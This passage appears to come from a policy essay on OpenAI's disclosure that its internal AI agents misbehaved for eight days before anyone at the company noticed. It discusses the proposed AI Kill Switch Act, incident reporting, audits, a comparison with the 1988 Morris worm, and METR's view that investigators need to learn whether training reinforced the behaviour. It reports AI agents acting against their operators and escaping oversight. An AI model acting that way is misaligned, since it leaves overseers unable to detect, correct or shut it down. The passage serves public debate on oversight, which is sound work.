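The day after OpenAI's disclosure, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran proposed the AI Kill Switch Act. Lieu said that "powerful AI systems can go rogue." The bill would require large AI companies to report safety incidents and to be able to shut their systems down, with penalties of up to $20 million a day.

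The timeline suggests that the duty to report would matter more than the switch. OpenAI could already stop its agents, and began stopping them on the day of its alert. For the eight days before that, nobody at the company knew there was anything to stop. Klonick adds that most existing and proposed AI rules don't cover systems a company uses only internally, which is where this attack began. She would require incident reports, independent audits of how companies contain their tests, security standards for those tests, and liability for harm to others. She writes that none of this requires believing that models are about to go rogue.

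People who do fear that can support much of the same list. Alexander welcomes a separate bill by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, which would make developers publish their case that a system is safe, report critical incidents and undergo audits.

*OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2026) cites the Morris worm as a precedent. A graduate student released this program in 1988 to measure the early internet, but it disabled about 6,000 computers, roughly a tenth of the network. Within weeks, the United States announced an emergency response team, which started with four part-time workers. Building a wider network of such teams took until about 2005, mainly because people in different organisations had to learn to trust one another.

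The comparison is useful for reporting and emergency response, but it leaves out that experts could explain the worm's behaviour more fully than the agents'. Programmers at MIT and Berkeley analysed the worm overnight because its behaviour was written in its code. The agents' messages show what they did and some of the reasons they gave, but not how training produced their behaviour.

That question matters when someone has to judge whether OpenAI has fixed the problem. According to The Decoder, METR thinks a full investigation should establish, among other things, whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour and whether the planned remedies would reliably address its causes. METR expects this to take weeks or months. Even without the skills to do this work, a legislator could require companies to open their training records to independent investigators and give them more than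 six days.
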